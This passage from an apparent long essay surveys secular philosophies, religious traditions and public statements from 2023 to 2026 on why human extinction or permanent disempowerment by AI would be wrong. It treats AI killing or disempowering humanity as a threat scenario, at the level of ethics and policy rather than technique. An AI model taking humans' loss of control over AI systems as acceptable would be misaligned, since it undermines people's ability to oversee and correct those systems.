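The parent in the earlier example holds a person-affecting view, so she does not count it as a loss if future generations never exist. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, who combined this kind of view with utilitarianism, concluded that people have no obligation to keep the species going, and that its end would not be bad if everyone chose not to have children.

Extinction by AI is still dreadful on this view, because it would kill billions of people who want to live. Leech at first planned to list holders of person-affecting views as exempt, but changed his mind. He suggested that they probably have to act too if the chance of extinction within a lifetime is around 1%. A 1% risk to the eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

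Whether people who count only present lives should put this risk ahead of other causes depends on what it costs to reduce. One of Leech's readers cited a model in which reducing extinction risk cost $100,000 for each present life saved, compared with about $3,500 for a mosquito-net charity. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per life for reducing the risk from AI alone. These estimates are too far apart to settle the question, and someone who counts only present lives could reasonably choose the nets.

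Many people hold a belief related to person-affecting views, that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. If future misery counts against having a future and future happiness never counts in favour, every possible future seems to be a net loss, and extinction seems desirable. Mogensen has argued that the ordinary belief does not imply that extinction is desirable.

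### Contractualism

Under the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle that would permit it. Individuals can object only on their own behalf, so a contractualist does not add up different people's small complaints until they outweigh one person's large one.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. Only the pain, the deaths and the trauma count for a contractualist. People who never exist have no point of view from which to reject anything, and the loss of civilization is not by itself a complaint any individual can make. Finneron-Burns concluded that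 extinction would not be wrong if it did no harm to living people against their will.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, replied that contractualism doesn't have to exclude possible people. They drew on Parfit's late suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it is not better for them than never existing. On that view, a possible person might have a claim to exist, though a different kind of claim from a living person's claim to be helped. This allows further objections to extinction, but if possible people have claims, couples who decide against having a child need to justify that decision to a possible person. Many contractualists like the theory partly because it doesn't require such justifications.

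### Kantian duties

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat the humanity in each person as an end, never merely as a means. A company that knowingly risks everyone's lives to win a market violates that duty to every living person. But a duty to respect people who exist does not obviously include a duty to ensure that others will come after them.

Leech explained this with a distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person can honour a value by acting on it, or promote it by bringing about more of it. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, whereas someone who promotes it might tell one lie to prevent ten. Leech thought Kantians only honour values, so they would have to prevent extinction only if doing so were itself a duty or part of one. Pummer thought any plausible deontologist must also promote values to some extent.

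The dispute matters less for AI companies than it seems to, because they already have a duty not to expose other people to a serious risk of death, whether or not they also have a duty to promote human survival. It matters more for bystanders, who have to decide how much time or money to give. Even they have the ordinary Kantian duty to help others in need, though it leaves them much choice about whom to help and how.

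Some philosophers in this tradition do object to the absence of people. Kant wrote in 1790 that without human beings all of creation would be a mere desert, with no final purpose. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would vanish from the world with them. He proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's action do not destroy the future possibility of human life. Clifton has examined whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad where the utilitarian account fails.

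Strict duties can also favor extinction. Deontologists usually think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit. Every child will suffer some harm, and none can agree to it beforehand, so a strict enough reading of the duty not to harm forbids having children. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warned that an AI system built to follow standard deontological rules would not necessarily be safe for humanity. He did not claim that human deontologists must accept extinction. He also described a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought we would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to our own kind, even if the aliens had the better impartial argument.

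Kantians object more directly to permanent disempowerment than to extinction that results from people freely choosing not to have children. People who live comfortably under AI systems they can never overrule have lost the standing to govern their own lives, and comfort does not make up for that loss.

### People who need a human future

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the American philosopher Scheffler argued that most of us rely on other people living after us far more than we notice. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He expected them to be dismayed, and to lose interest in many of the things they now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in looking for a cure that could take decades to find and would then help people only briefly.

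Part of that dismay would be for friends and children who die in the collision. To exclude this part, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, yet most people sink into apathy and despair, which Scheffler found plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, possibly including reading, music and good food.

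Scheffler concluded that our selfishness is surprisingly limited, since in some respects the existence of strangers who have not been born matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and no government treats this as a crisis, but we would see it as a catastrophe to learn that no more children would be born. One objection is that the last generation would only fear growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replied that even if robots could look after them, he could not believe that people would face the end calmly.

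If Scheffler is right, even a theory that counts only living people has a reason to oppose extinction, because the prospect of it would make their lives much less valuable. This could also give a contractualist a complaint to consider, at least from people who had not chosen extinction. But the evidence is a novel and some guesses about how we would feel, as Scheffler admitted. He spoke only for people who share his attitudes, and mainly for those who do not expect a life after death. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that people would lose so much, since they would still have comfort, pleasure and whatever else they value for its own sake.

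In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argued that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art or a wonder of nature is. The fitting response to such a thing is to preserve it, just as someone who loves a cathedral wants it to stay standing but has no wish to fill the country with copies. So we can have a reason to keep humanity going without a reason to create as many people as possible, and this avoids the objection that utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness. On this account, even a peaceful, voluntary extinction would be a loss, though not a loss to any individual.

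Frick's argument depends on what "humanity" means, and a later paper by Finneron-Burns, *'Humanity'*, notes that philosophers use the word in many different ways. Someone who values the biological species would want to preserve something different from someone who values human culture. The argument also leaves open how much people alive today must give up. If a cathedral needed a whole town's labour every year, the townspeople might fairly let it fall, and asking people to have unwanted children for the sake of humanity's value would be even harder to justify.

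### Those who would welcome the end

The South African philosopher David Benatar is the best-known antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to bring people into existence. He argued in 2006 that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, a person who never exists avoids all of life's pain and misses nothing. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concluded that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people.

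Benatar thinks death is usually a serious harm to someone who already exists, and he did not conclude that anyone should kill existing people. Torres reports that Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out, and that most philosophers who favour extinction rule out methods that cause suffering, shorten lives or violate people's rights. Benatar could therefore sincerely sign a statement against AI killing everyone.

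Strict negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, are harder to include in the agreement. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that their view would require a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity with a weapon to do so. Many people take that as proof that the view is false, but anyone who accepts the conclusion does not share even the narrow aim of preventing extinction.

Others object out of concern for the rest of nature. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that other living things would probably greet our disappearance with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" More recently, Todd May argued that the torment humans inflict on animals should make us take seriously the idea that our extinction would be morally desirable. Toby Handfield expects this sort of conflict to grow, with our strongest reasons for carrying on coming from attachment to particular people and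 projects, while impartial reasons eventually favour ending the species.

### What people who aren't philosophers think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about the three outcomes. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. In their main experiment, 1,251 people in Britain ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

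Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should choose the first step, since it kills four times as many people, and most participants did choose it. Different groups saw different versions of the question, in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, a note reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, or survival led to a very long and happy future. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

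| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. The American results were similar to the British ones, except that the effect of sterility was too small to be statistically significant. That exception matters for Scheffler's conjecture, because sterility is the situation in James's novel. The people focused on existential risk answered very differently from everyone else, so those most active in warning about extinction may have an unusual reason for fearing it.

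Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims of extinction and forget the future. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. But participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, so it is hard to tell how many of them gave answers that reflected what they really believed.

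In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but let people answer "neither good nor bad". In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% called it bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Between 6% and 9% in each sample called it good. Asked why it would be bad, people agreed most strongly with three reasons: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, they thought a painless extinction less bad than a painful one, but still bad. Many people, then, do object to humanity's absence when that reason is suggested to them.

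Their agreement weakened when they had to weigh extinction against other problems. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### Where the theories divide

People who held any of the positions below would condemn an AI system for killing everyone next year, though a utilitarian would do so only if they expected that the future would otherwise be good or that the deaths would be painful. They would disagree about extinction that happened because everyone freely stopped having children.

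| Position | What it protects | Objection to a voluntary, painless end |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of wellbeing, present and future | Very strong, if future lives would be good |
| Person-affecting views | People who exist or will exist anyway | None, unless the living suffer from it |
| Contractualism | Each person's own claims | None, on Finneron-Burns's reading |
| Kantian ethics | The dignity and freedom of persons | Disputed |
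| Scheffler's argument | The future that gives our projects their point | Strong |
| Frick's argument | Humanity, for its own sake | Strong |
| Benatar's antinatalism | Possible people, from the harm of existing | None, since he would welcome it |

A statement against "extinction by AI" does not reveal this division, because "extinction" covers both the killing and the absence of people afterward. In the usual scenario the two happen together, so signatories don't have to say which they object to. The parent and the utilitarian from the earlier example can both sign, and so can Benatar, who wants humanity to end but can still object to the killing.

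The parent and the utilitarian would disagree if a government could afford to remove only one of two risks. The first is a 2% chance of an AI disaster that kills 80% of humanity, after which the survivors recover. The second is a 1% chance of one that kills everybody. With eight billion people alive, the first risk carries 128 million expected deaths and the second carries 80 million. The parent signed a statement against extinction in good faith, but she counts only these deaths, so she would remove the first risk. The utilitarian adds a 1% chance of losing Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, or a hundred trillion expected lives, and would remove the second.

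## What religious and non-Western traditions say against human extinction

About three-quarters of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, so an agreement on avoiding AI catastrophe has to make sense to them too. Many believers can also object to extinction that everyone alive has agreed to, which several secular theories allow. If human life belongs to God, or to a family that includes its ancestors, the people alive at one moment have no right to end it. The scholars and religious leaders below speak for themselves or for one school, and others in the same traditions disagree with them.

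### Three arguments from Aquinas

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) drew three arguments against human extinction from the premises of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose work still shapes Catholic moral theology.

The natural law argument starts from Aquinas's belief that God governs the universe according to a plan. People cannot know the plan directly, but they can partly infer it from the inclinations God gave them. Like everything that exists, humans tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise young. Because they can reason, they also seek the truth, above all about God. Continuing the species is therefore part of what God wants of humanity. Aquinas assigned this duty to people as a group, and he approved of individuals staying celibate for the sake of contemplation. If humanity wiped itself out, it would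 permanently fail in this duty and in every other human purpose, since all of them require living people.

Riedener's argument from humility concerns how extinction would come about. Aquinas considered pride the gravest sin, which he understood as wanting a greatness beyond what God has assigned to us. Decisions about life and death belong to God. People who died out because they could not control their own weapons or AI systems would have overestimated their mastery, and would in effect have decided that an enormous number of future people should never live. Riedener imagines a future in which we survive and ten billion people at a time live hundred-year lives for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives. The believer in the earlier example reasons similarly when she says no engineer has the right to risk a gift from God.

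The third argument depends on humanity's place in creation. Aquinas held that humans are the only creatures with bodies who can know the truth about God, and that this ability makes them the image of God. On this view, extinction would destroy the most valuable part of the physical universe. A world of flourishing societies would differ in kind from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, whereas for standard utilitarians, Riedener points out, the two differ only in degree.

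A Christian can accept any of these arguments without the others. Riedener also thinks they don't depend on Aquinas's stricter rulings, such as his condemnation of sex that cannot produce children. But Christians have not always wanted the species to continue. The apostle Paul wished everyone could be celibate like him, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered procreation evil.

Riedener limited his conclusion to extinction that humans cause and in which no non-human intelligence replaces them. This leaves out much of the concern about AI, since in many scenarios the AI systems that kill everyone carry on afterwards. The arguments from natural law and humility seem to apply there too, because humanity would still have failed to continue and lost control of its own invention. It is less clear whether the argument from the image of God applies. Riedener asked whether humans who turned themselves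 into AI would miss their purpose or fulfil it, and whether a more perfect form of reason would make the cosmos more valuable, but he left both questions open.

Riedener answered two moral objections. The first is that AI developers do not intend to kill anyone, and Aquinas allowed people to cause some harms that they foresee but do not intend. A person may kill an attacker, for instance, if she aims only to save her own life. But this doctrine of double effect requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and the harmful act to be necessary to achieve the good. Riedener compared humanity's present course to speeding through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting. He considered safety research and international agreements obligatory because they would lower the risk while sacrificing few of the benefits.

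The other objection is that Christian charity starts with people close at hand, such as the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Riedener replied that avoiding extinction falls under the duty not to kill rather than under charity, and that nobody can make up for neglecting that duty by giving generously to the poor. This makes the Thomist duty stricter than the utilitarian one, which competes with every other good cause. But the doctrine of double effect still lets people weigh a technology's risks against the good it would do. The argument also treats humanity as a single agent, so a Christian who has never worked on AI could reasonably ask what she herself is doing wrong.

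### Pope Leo XIV on responsibility and control

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, on protecting human beings in the age of AI. On 30 October, he made five points that drew on the encyclical in a speech to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*).

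He began by denying that the future of AI is fixed. People are responsible for guiding AI, changing it and, when necessary, rejecting some of its uses. He thought a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

He next said that machines are tools, not persons. In the encyclical he had written that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

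Leo also said that humans must never delegate decisions that affect life, freedom or the use of force, and that these must remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He said that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, especially those most in need. He also said that the world already knows many of the right ethical principles but lacks institutions to apply them, and he asked for shared standards, independent oversight, and remedies for people whom AI harms.

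These points apply more directly to permanent disempowerment, and none of them is an argument about extinction. AI systems that nobody could overrule would violate the limit on delegation even if they ruled kindly. A Kantian would object that people had lost their freedom, whereas Leo objects that they would have given up decisions for which they remain responsible. Leo's objection would therefore stand even if a majority had voted to hand those decisions over.

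Leo stated the five points almost entirely without theology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended the meeting, fully endorsed all five in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Catholics can trace them to the belief that God created each person with a special dignity, and others can accept them for different reasons, much as Rawls hoped citizens would accept shared political principles.

### Islamic trusteeship

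The historian David Engels writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* that Muslims have no unified doctrine on AI. Most jurists treat AI as permissible in itself and judge it by how people use it. Those who object to particular uses often start from the idea that humans hold the earth in trust.

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, or deputy, on earth. The angels ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, and God replies that he knows what they do not. Many Muslims conclude that people are trustees who answer to God for the condition of the world. *Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* uses this idea to answer Hans Jonas, who had asked why anyone has duties to future generations. A Muslim could also use the passage to answer the aliens in Bernard Williams's thought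 experiment without appealing to loyalty to our own kind, since God created humanity after hearing the angels' objection.

The Qur'an also likens killing one person, except as punishment for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, to killing all of humanity, and saving one person to saving all of humanity. This verse concerns individual killings, but someone who accepts it can hardly be indifferent to the death of everyone.

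The *maqasid*, the purposes of Islamic law, give jurists a more systematic basis for opposing extinction. Al-Ghazali in the eleventh century and al-Shatibi in the fourteenth taught that the law protects five necessities: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. Earlier jurists applied the protection of offspring mostly to marriage and sexual conduct. Some scholars now read it more broadly, as a duty to keep the human species on earth for as long as God permits. They can also cite Umar, the second caliph, who declined to divide conquered farmland among his soldiers because he wanted later generations to benefit from it.

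In the Tabah Foundation's *Obligations to Future Generations*, the jurist Musa Furber observed that one generation's actions can determine whether later ones exist. He thought that Islamic law contained the fundamentals for dealing with such questions but that scholars had not developed them far enough. Muslims who oppose human extinction on these grounds are therefore extending the tradition to a new case rather than repeating an established ruling.

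Yaqub Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, approached AI through two stories about Moses. He compared AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes and so helped a tyrant stay in power. He also compared AI systems trained on humanity's writing and art to the golden calf, which the Israelites made by melting down their own valuables and then worshipped because it seemed to make a sound. He wanted a future in which people and communities can still refuse AI without suffering for it. He did not discuss extinction, but anyone who accepts his argument has a religious reason to resist disempowerment, because submission to a machine comes close to idolatry. Assahifa's commentary *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* treats the expectation that artificial creatures will replace humans as a danger to both Islam and humanity.

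### Jewish law and the inhabited world

Jewish law makes having children a commandment, based on God's instruction in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply". In the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, the school of Shammai rules that a man fulfills this commandment by having two sons, while the school of Hillel requires a son and a daughter. Because the duty ends after two children, it doesn't require the largest possible population, but it does rule out a general refusal to have children.

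The same schools argued about a man who was half slave and half free, which could happen when one of two owners released him. He could marry neither a slave nor a free woman. The school of Shammai objected to leaving him unable to marry because, as the prophet Isaiah had said, God did not create the world "a waste" but formed it for people to live in. The school of Hillel conceded, and the rabbis ruled that a court must force the remaining owner to free him. They treated keeping the world inhabited as important enough to override a property right.

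Under Jewish law, judges in capital cases had to warn witnesses that destroying one life is like destroying a whole world. The Qur'an repeats this idea as something God told the Children of Israel. Saving a life also overrides almost every other Jewish commandment, including the Sabbath.

Immanuel Jakobovits, an Orthodox rabbi who later became Britain's chief rabbi, applied Jewish law to human extinction in 1962, when nuclear war was the main threat. He reasoned from the law's limits on self-defence that a country could not justify a defensive war likely to destroy both sides, let alone the whole human race. If it had to choose between mutual destruction and surrender, it should surrender. Jakobovits was thinking of a human conqueror, whose rule might end one day, so he might have judged permanent disempowerment differently.

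Some in the tradition doubted that humanity was a good thing. The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, describes how the schools of Hillel and Shammai debated for two and a half years whether it would have been better if God had never created human beings. They voted that it would have been, but added that since people do exist, people should examine their conduct. David Benatar, the antinatalist philosopher discussed earlier, would agree with the vote, but the rabbis did not conclude from it that anyone should stop having children.

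### Buddhist views of human birth

Buddhists can give a strong reason to value human life and also a reason to doubt that extinction would matter much. In an early text, the Buddha describes a blind turtle that surfaces once every hundred years in an ocean where a yoke with a single hole drifts with the wind. The turtle is more likely to put its head through the hole than a being in one of the lower realms is to be born human again. Human birth is precious because humans are well placed to reach awakening. Animals and beings in hell suffer too much or understand too little, and gods live too pleasantly to feel a need for release.

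If no human bodies remained, beings could no longer be born human, at least in this world. A comfortable but powerless life under AI might also worry a Buddhist, because people could become like the gods, with every pleasure and no reason to practise. These conclusions follow fairly naturally from the traditional account of human birth, though Buddhists have not generally drawn them about AI.

The philosopher Calvin Baker, however, argued in 2022 that efforts to safeguard humanity's long-term future are ultimately futile from the perspective of classical Indian Buddhism. In this worldview, beings who have not reached enlightenment are reborn after death into further unsatisfactory lives, so neither human extinction nor human survival would free them from the cycle. Safeguarding the future was one of several projects Baker considered that are popular with effective altruists, who try to use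 evidence to do as much good as possible. He suggested that Buddhists have more reason to help beings reach enlightenment.

On this view, human extinction is neither an enormous loss, as a total utilitarian would hold, nor a relief, as it would be to someone who wants all suffering to stop. Even so, the first of the five precepts that lay Buddhists undertake is not to kill, and an AI company that risked everyone's life would show very little compassion.

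Other Buddhists have treated humanity's survival as urgent. Josei Toda, the leader of the Japanese lay movement Soka Gakkai, called for a ban on nuclear weapons in 1957 because they threatened everyone's right to live. An early Buddhist text, the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta*, describes a near-extinction. People become so cruel that for seven days they hunt one another like animals. A few hide in forests and caves. When they come out, they embrace, delighted to find each other alive, and resolve to stop killing. Their descendants live longer and longer, and eventually the next Buddha, Metteyya, appears among them. The story makes survivors essential to the future of Buddhism, but it assumes that some people will survive.

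### Ancestors and descendants

Confucians tend to discuss obligations to the future in terms of the family. In the fourth century BCE, Mencius said that the worst way to fail one's parents is to have no descendants. In their view, children receive their bodies from their parents and owe them care in life and rites after death, and only later generations can continue those rites. Confucian critics of Buddhism complained for centuries that celibate monks left no descendants to do so.

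Mencius was talking about one family, which in practice usually meant a male line. A childless couple can adopt an heir from a relative, but extinction would end every line at once and leave no one to remember the dead. Every family would fail in the same way, including those of people who had no part in causing the extinction.

Other Confucians extended the family to the whole world. In the eleventh century Zhang Zai described heaven as his father, earth as his mother and all people as his brothers and sisters. He also gave scholars the task of opening an age of peace for ten thousand generations. The modern Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming developed the classical idea that humans form a trinity with heaven and earth and help them to create and sustain life. *The Ecological Turn in New Confucian Humanism* (2001) is about the environment rather than extinction, but people who think humans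 have this role would see human extinction as damage to the cosmos as well as to the dead. Their view resembles that of Aquinas but does not need a creator who gives commands.

Philosophers of Ubuntu, a moral outlook from southern Africa, also count the dead and the unborn as members of the community. Ubuntu's best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes the community as having three parts: the living, the "living-dead" whom their families still remember and honour, and those not yet born. Someone who thinks of community this way can object to extinction without deciding whether possible people have rights, because future members already belong to the community and extinction would deprive it of them.

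Kevin Behrens, another South African philosopher, developed this idea in a 2012 article on duties to future generations in African thought. He argued that people should be grateful to their ancestors for leaving them a habitable world, and that they show this gratitude by doing the same for their successors. Behrens was concerned with the environment, but his argument would also count against extinction, because a generation that let humanity die out would pass nothing on. The argument is incomplete, though, because it covers what people should leave their descendants and mostly assumes that they will have descendants.

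African philosophers disagree about how far into the future such duties extend. The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti, who made the idea of the living-dead widely known in 1969, also claimed that time in traditional African thought has a long past, a present and almost no future. He based this partly on two East African languages that have no verb tenses for the distant future. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected this generalization, citing evidence from the Akan people of West Africa. If Mbiti were right about some communities, their members might have a strong duty to the next generation but little to say about people who might live in a million years.

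Confucians and Ubuntu thinkers could object even to the voluntary extinction that Narveson and Finneron-Burns would accept, because the family or community includes more people than those who agreed to it. The duty is also easier to feel than one based on 10<sup>17</sup> possible lives, since it begins with particular parents and children.

### If the end of the world belongs to God

In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. People who expect God to end the world soon may see little point in protecting it. Others may think AI can't cause human extinction because God will preserve humanity. In Genesis, for example, God promises after the flood never again to destroy all life by water.

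Riedener thinks neither belief excuses carelessness. Christians believe that God governs road accidents too, and they still stop at red lights. God did not mention AI in his promise after the flood, and the Book of Revelation describes the nations gathering for war shortly before the earth disappears. Trust in God may console people about whatever happens, but it is no guide to what they may risk. Dominic Roser, who has also written about Christianity and the far future, thinks faith justifies giving up some control. Riedener replied that this position is unstable, because God's existence would seem to require either full caution or none. That reply seems too strong, since a believer could take every reasonable precaution and still refuse desperate measures that she would consider if everything depended on her.

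Jewish and Muslim texts contain similar warnings against using God's plans as an excuse. In the Talmud, King Hezekiah has no children because he has foreseen that they would be wicked. The prophet Isaiah tells him that God's secrets are none of his business and that he should do what God commanded. According to a well-known hadith, or report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, anyone holding a palm seedling when the last hour arrives should plant it if he can. In another hadith, a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to do both.

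People who believe the end is approaching can still plan prudently for the future. James Watt, a Pentecostal Christian who became US interior secretary in 1981, told Congress he did not know how many generations would live before the Lord returned, but that people had to manage resources so that those generations would have what they needed. Critics often quoted only the part about the Lord's return.

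Other believers think God's authority over humanity's end makes the duty stricter. If only God may decide when humanity ends, a company that takes a 5% chance of ending it is assuming a power that belongs to God, however large the expected benefits. In the Qur'an, God warns that he could replace a disobedient people with others, but a Muslim can accept God's right to do this and still deny that engineers have the same right.

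The belief that the end is in God's hands is a poor guide to how someone will act. One person who holds it may conclude that AI safety is unnecessary, while another may conclude that building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) is blasphemous.

### What comes before survival

In all these traditions, some things matter more than staying alive. The rabbis ruled that a Jew should die rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual sins. Al-Shatibi put religion first among the five necessities. UNEP's *Al Mizan*, an Islamic statement on the environment, says the deepest purpose of our lives is to serve God by doing good. Confucius said that a government forced to choose should give up weapons and food before the people's trust, since everyone has always had to die. Mencius said he would give up his life rather than what was right.

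Most of these rankings are about what one person or one community should be willing to lose. A martyr dies believing that others will keep the faith. Nobody would keep it after human extinction, so protecting religion, or trust between a government and its people, ordinarily requires protecting the species. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, Rabbi Ishmael ben Elisha did suggest that, because the authorities were preventing Jews from keeping the commandments, Jews ought by rights to stop marrying and having children and let Abraham's line end. But he advised against decreeing this, since people would not obey.

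Rankings of this kind limit what believers may do to prevent extinction. Riedener says that Thomists must not kill, lie or steal to prevent it, whereas a utilitarian would presumably have to kill an innocent scientist if that lowered the risk. He expects the difference to matter little in practice, because safety research and diplomacy do not require anyone to do wrong. He is right about those measures, but the difference would matter more if governments considered bombing another country's data centres. A Thomist and a utilitarian who had supported the same treaty could then disagree about how to enforce it.

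For Buddhists who think as Baker does, release from suffering limits the acceptable means of ensuring survival and also competes with survival as an aim. They could, without inconsistency, spend their time teaching meditation instead of preventing AI catastrophe.

### Who could join an overlapping consensus

Religious leaders have signed public statements about AI, but a signature does not show whether they have their own reason to keep supporting the aim of preventing human extinction when that requires sacrifice. Thomists who accept Riedener's arguments have such a reason, as do Jews who reason like Jakobovits and Muslims who read the protection of offspring as a duty to the species. Confucians and Ubuntu thinkers can have one too if they extend their duties toward their own descendants to all of humanity. None of these reasons depends on how powerful the group is, so all of these people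 could join an overlapping consensus against extinction.

Buddhists can join an agreement to avoid AI catastrophe for the sake of the people AI would kill, and Toda's followers would go further. But those who share Baker's view have no comparable reason to object if humanity slowly dies out without violence, so on that question they merely don't oppose those who do object. Similarly, Christians, Jews and Muslims who are sure that God will prevent extinction may sign a statement against it, but they have little reason to give up anything to make it less likely.

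These traditions give less support for avoiding permanent disempowerment than for avoiding extinction. Leo and Chaudhary both give religious reasons to keep humans in control, but Jakobovits preferred surrender to destruction, which suggests that avoiding disempowerment is a lower priority. Confucians could disagree among themselves. Those who follow Zhang Zai and Tu would want people to keep taking part in the work of heaven and earth. But some followers of Mencius might accept a wise and benevolent AI that nobody could remove, because he judged rulers largely by how well they cared for the people.

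## Public statements on AI extinction and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2023 and November 2026, thousands of people signed one or more of four public statements about advanced AI. Two American nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, organized or promoted them. The demands grew more specific, from taking extinction seriously to banning superintelligence and then to rejecting one named company. Some of the same people had the chance to sign all four, so which ones they signed shows how much people who agree about the danger still agree when someone proposes acting on it.

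### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists people outside computing, such as the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and researchers from China and Russia. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

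The organizers thought experts were finding it hard to talk openly about the worst risks. They believed a short statement would let experts do so and would create "common knowledge", meaning that each worried expert would know how many others were worried and that the others knew this too. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Hinton had a personal reason to value the chance to speak, since he had avoided criticizing AI companies while working for Google and had only just resigned.

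Some people could sign the statement because it required so little of them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Altman criticized that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did not call for a pause.

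The sentence is a very abstract general agreement in Sunstein's sense. It contains no estimate of the risk and no instruction to anyone. The comparison with nuclear war doesn't settle what signatories should do either, because governments that fear nuclear war also keep nuclear weapons, believing that the weapons prevent it. Similarly, the head of an AI company could sign in good faith and keep building more powerful systems, believing that a careful company should get there before a careless one.

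The 2023 statement does not mention permanent disempowerment, so signing it did not commit anyone to a position on that risk. In the press release, Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks of AI, along with misinformation and malicious use, and treated the threat to human existence as a separate, future risk. He probably meant something milder than permanent disempowerment.

### A ban with two conditions

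The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 was much more demanding. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

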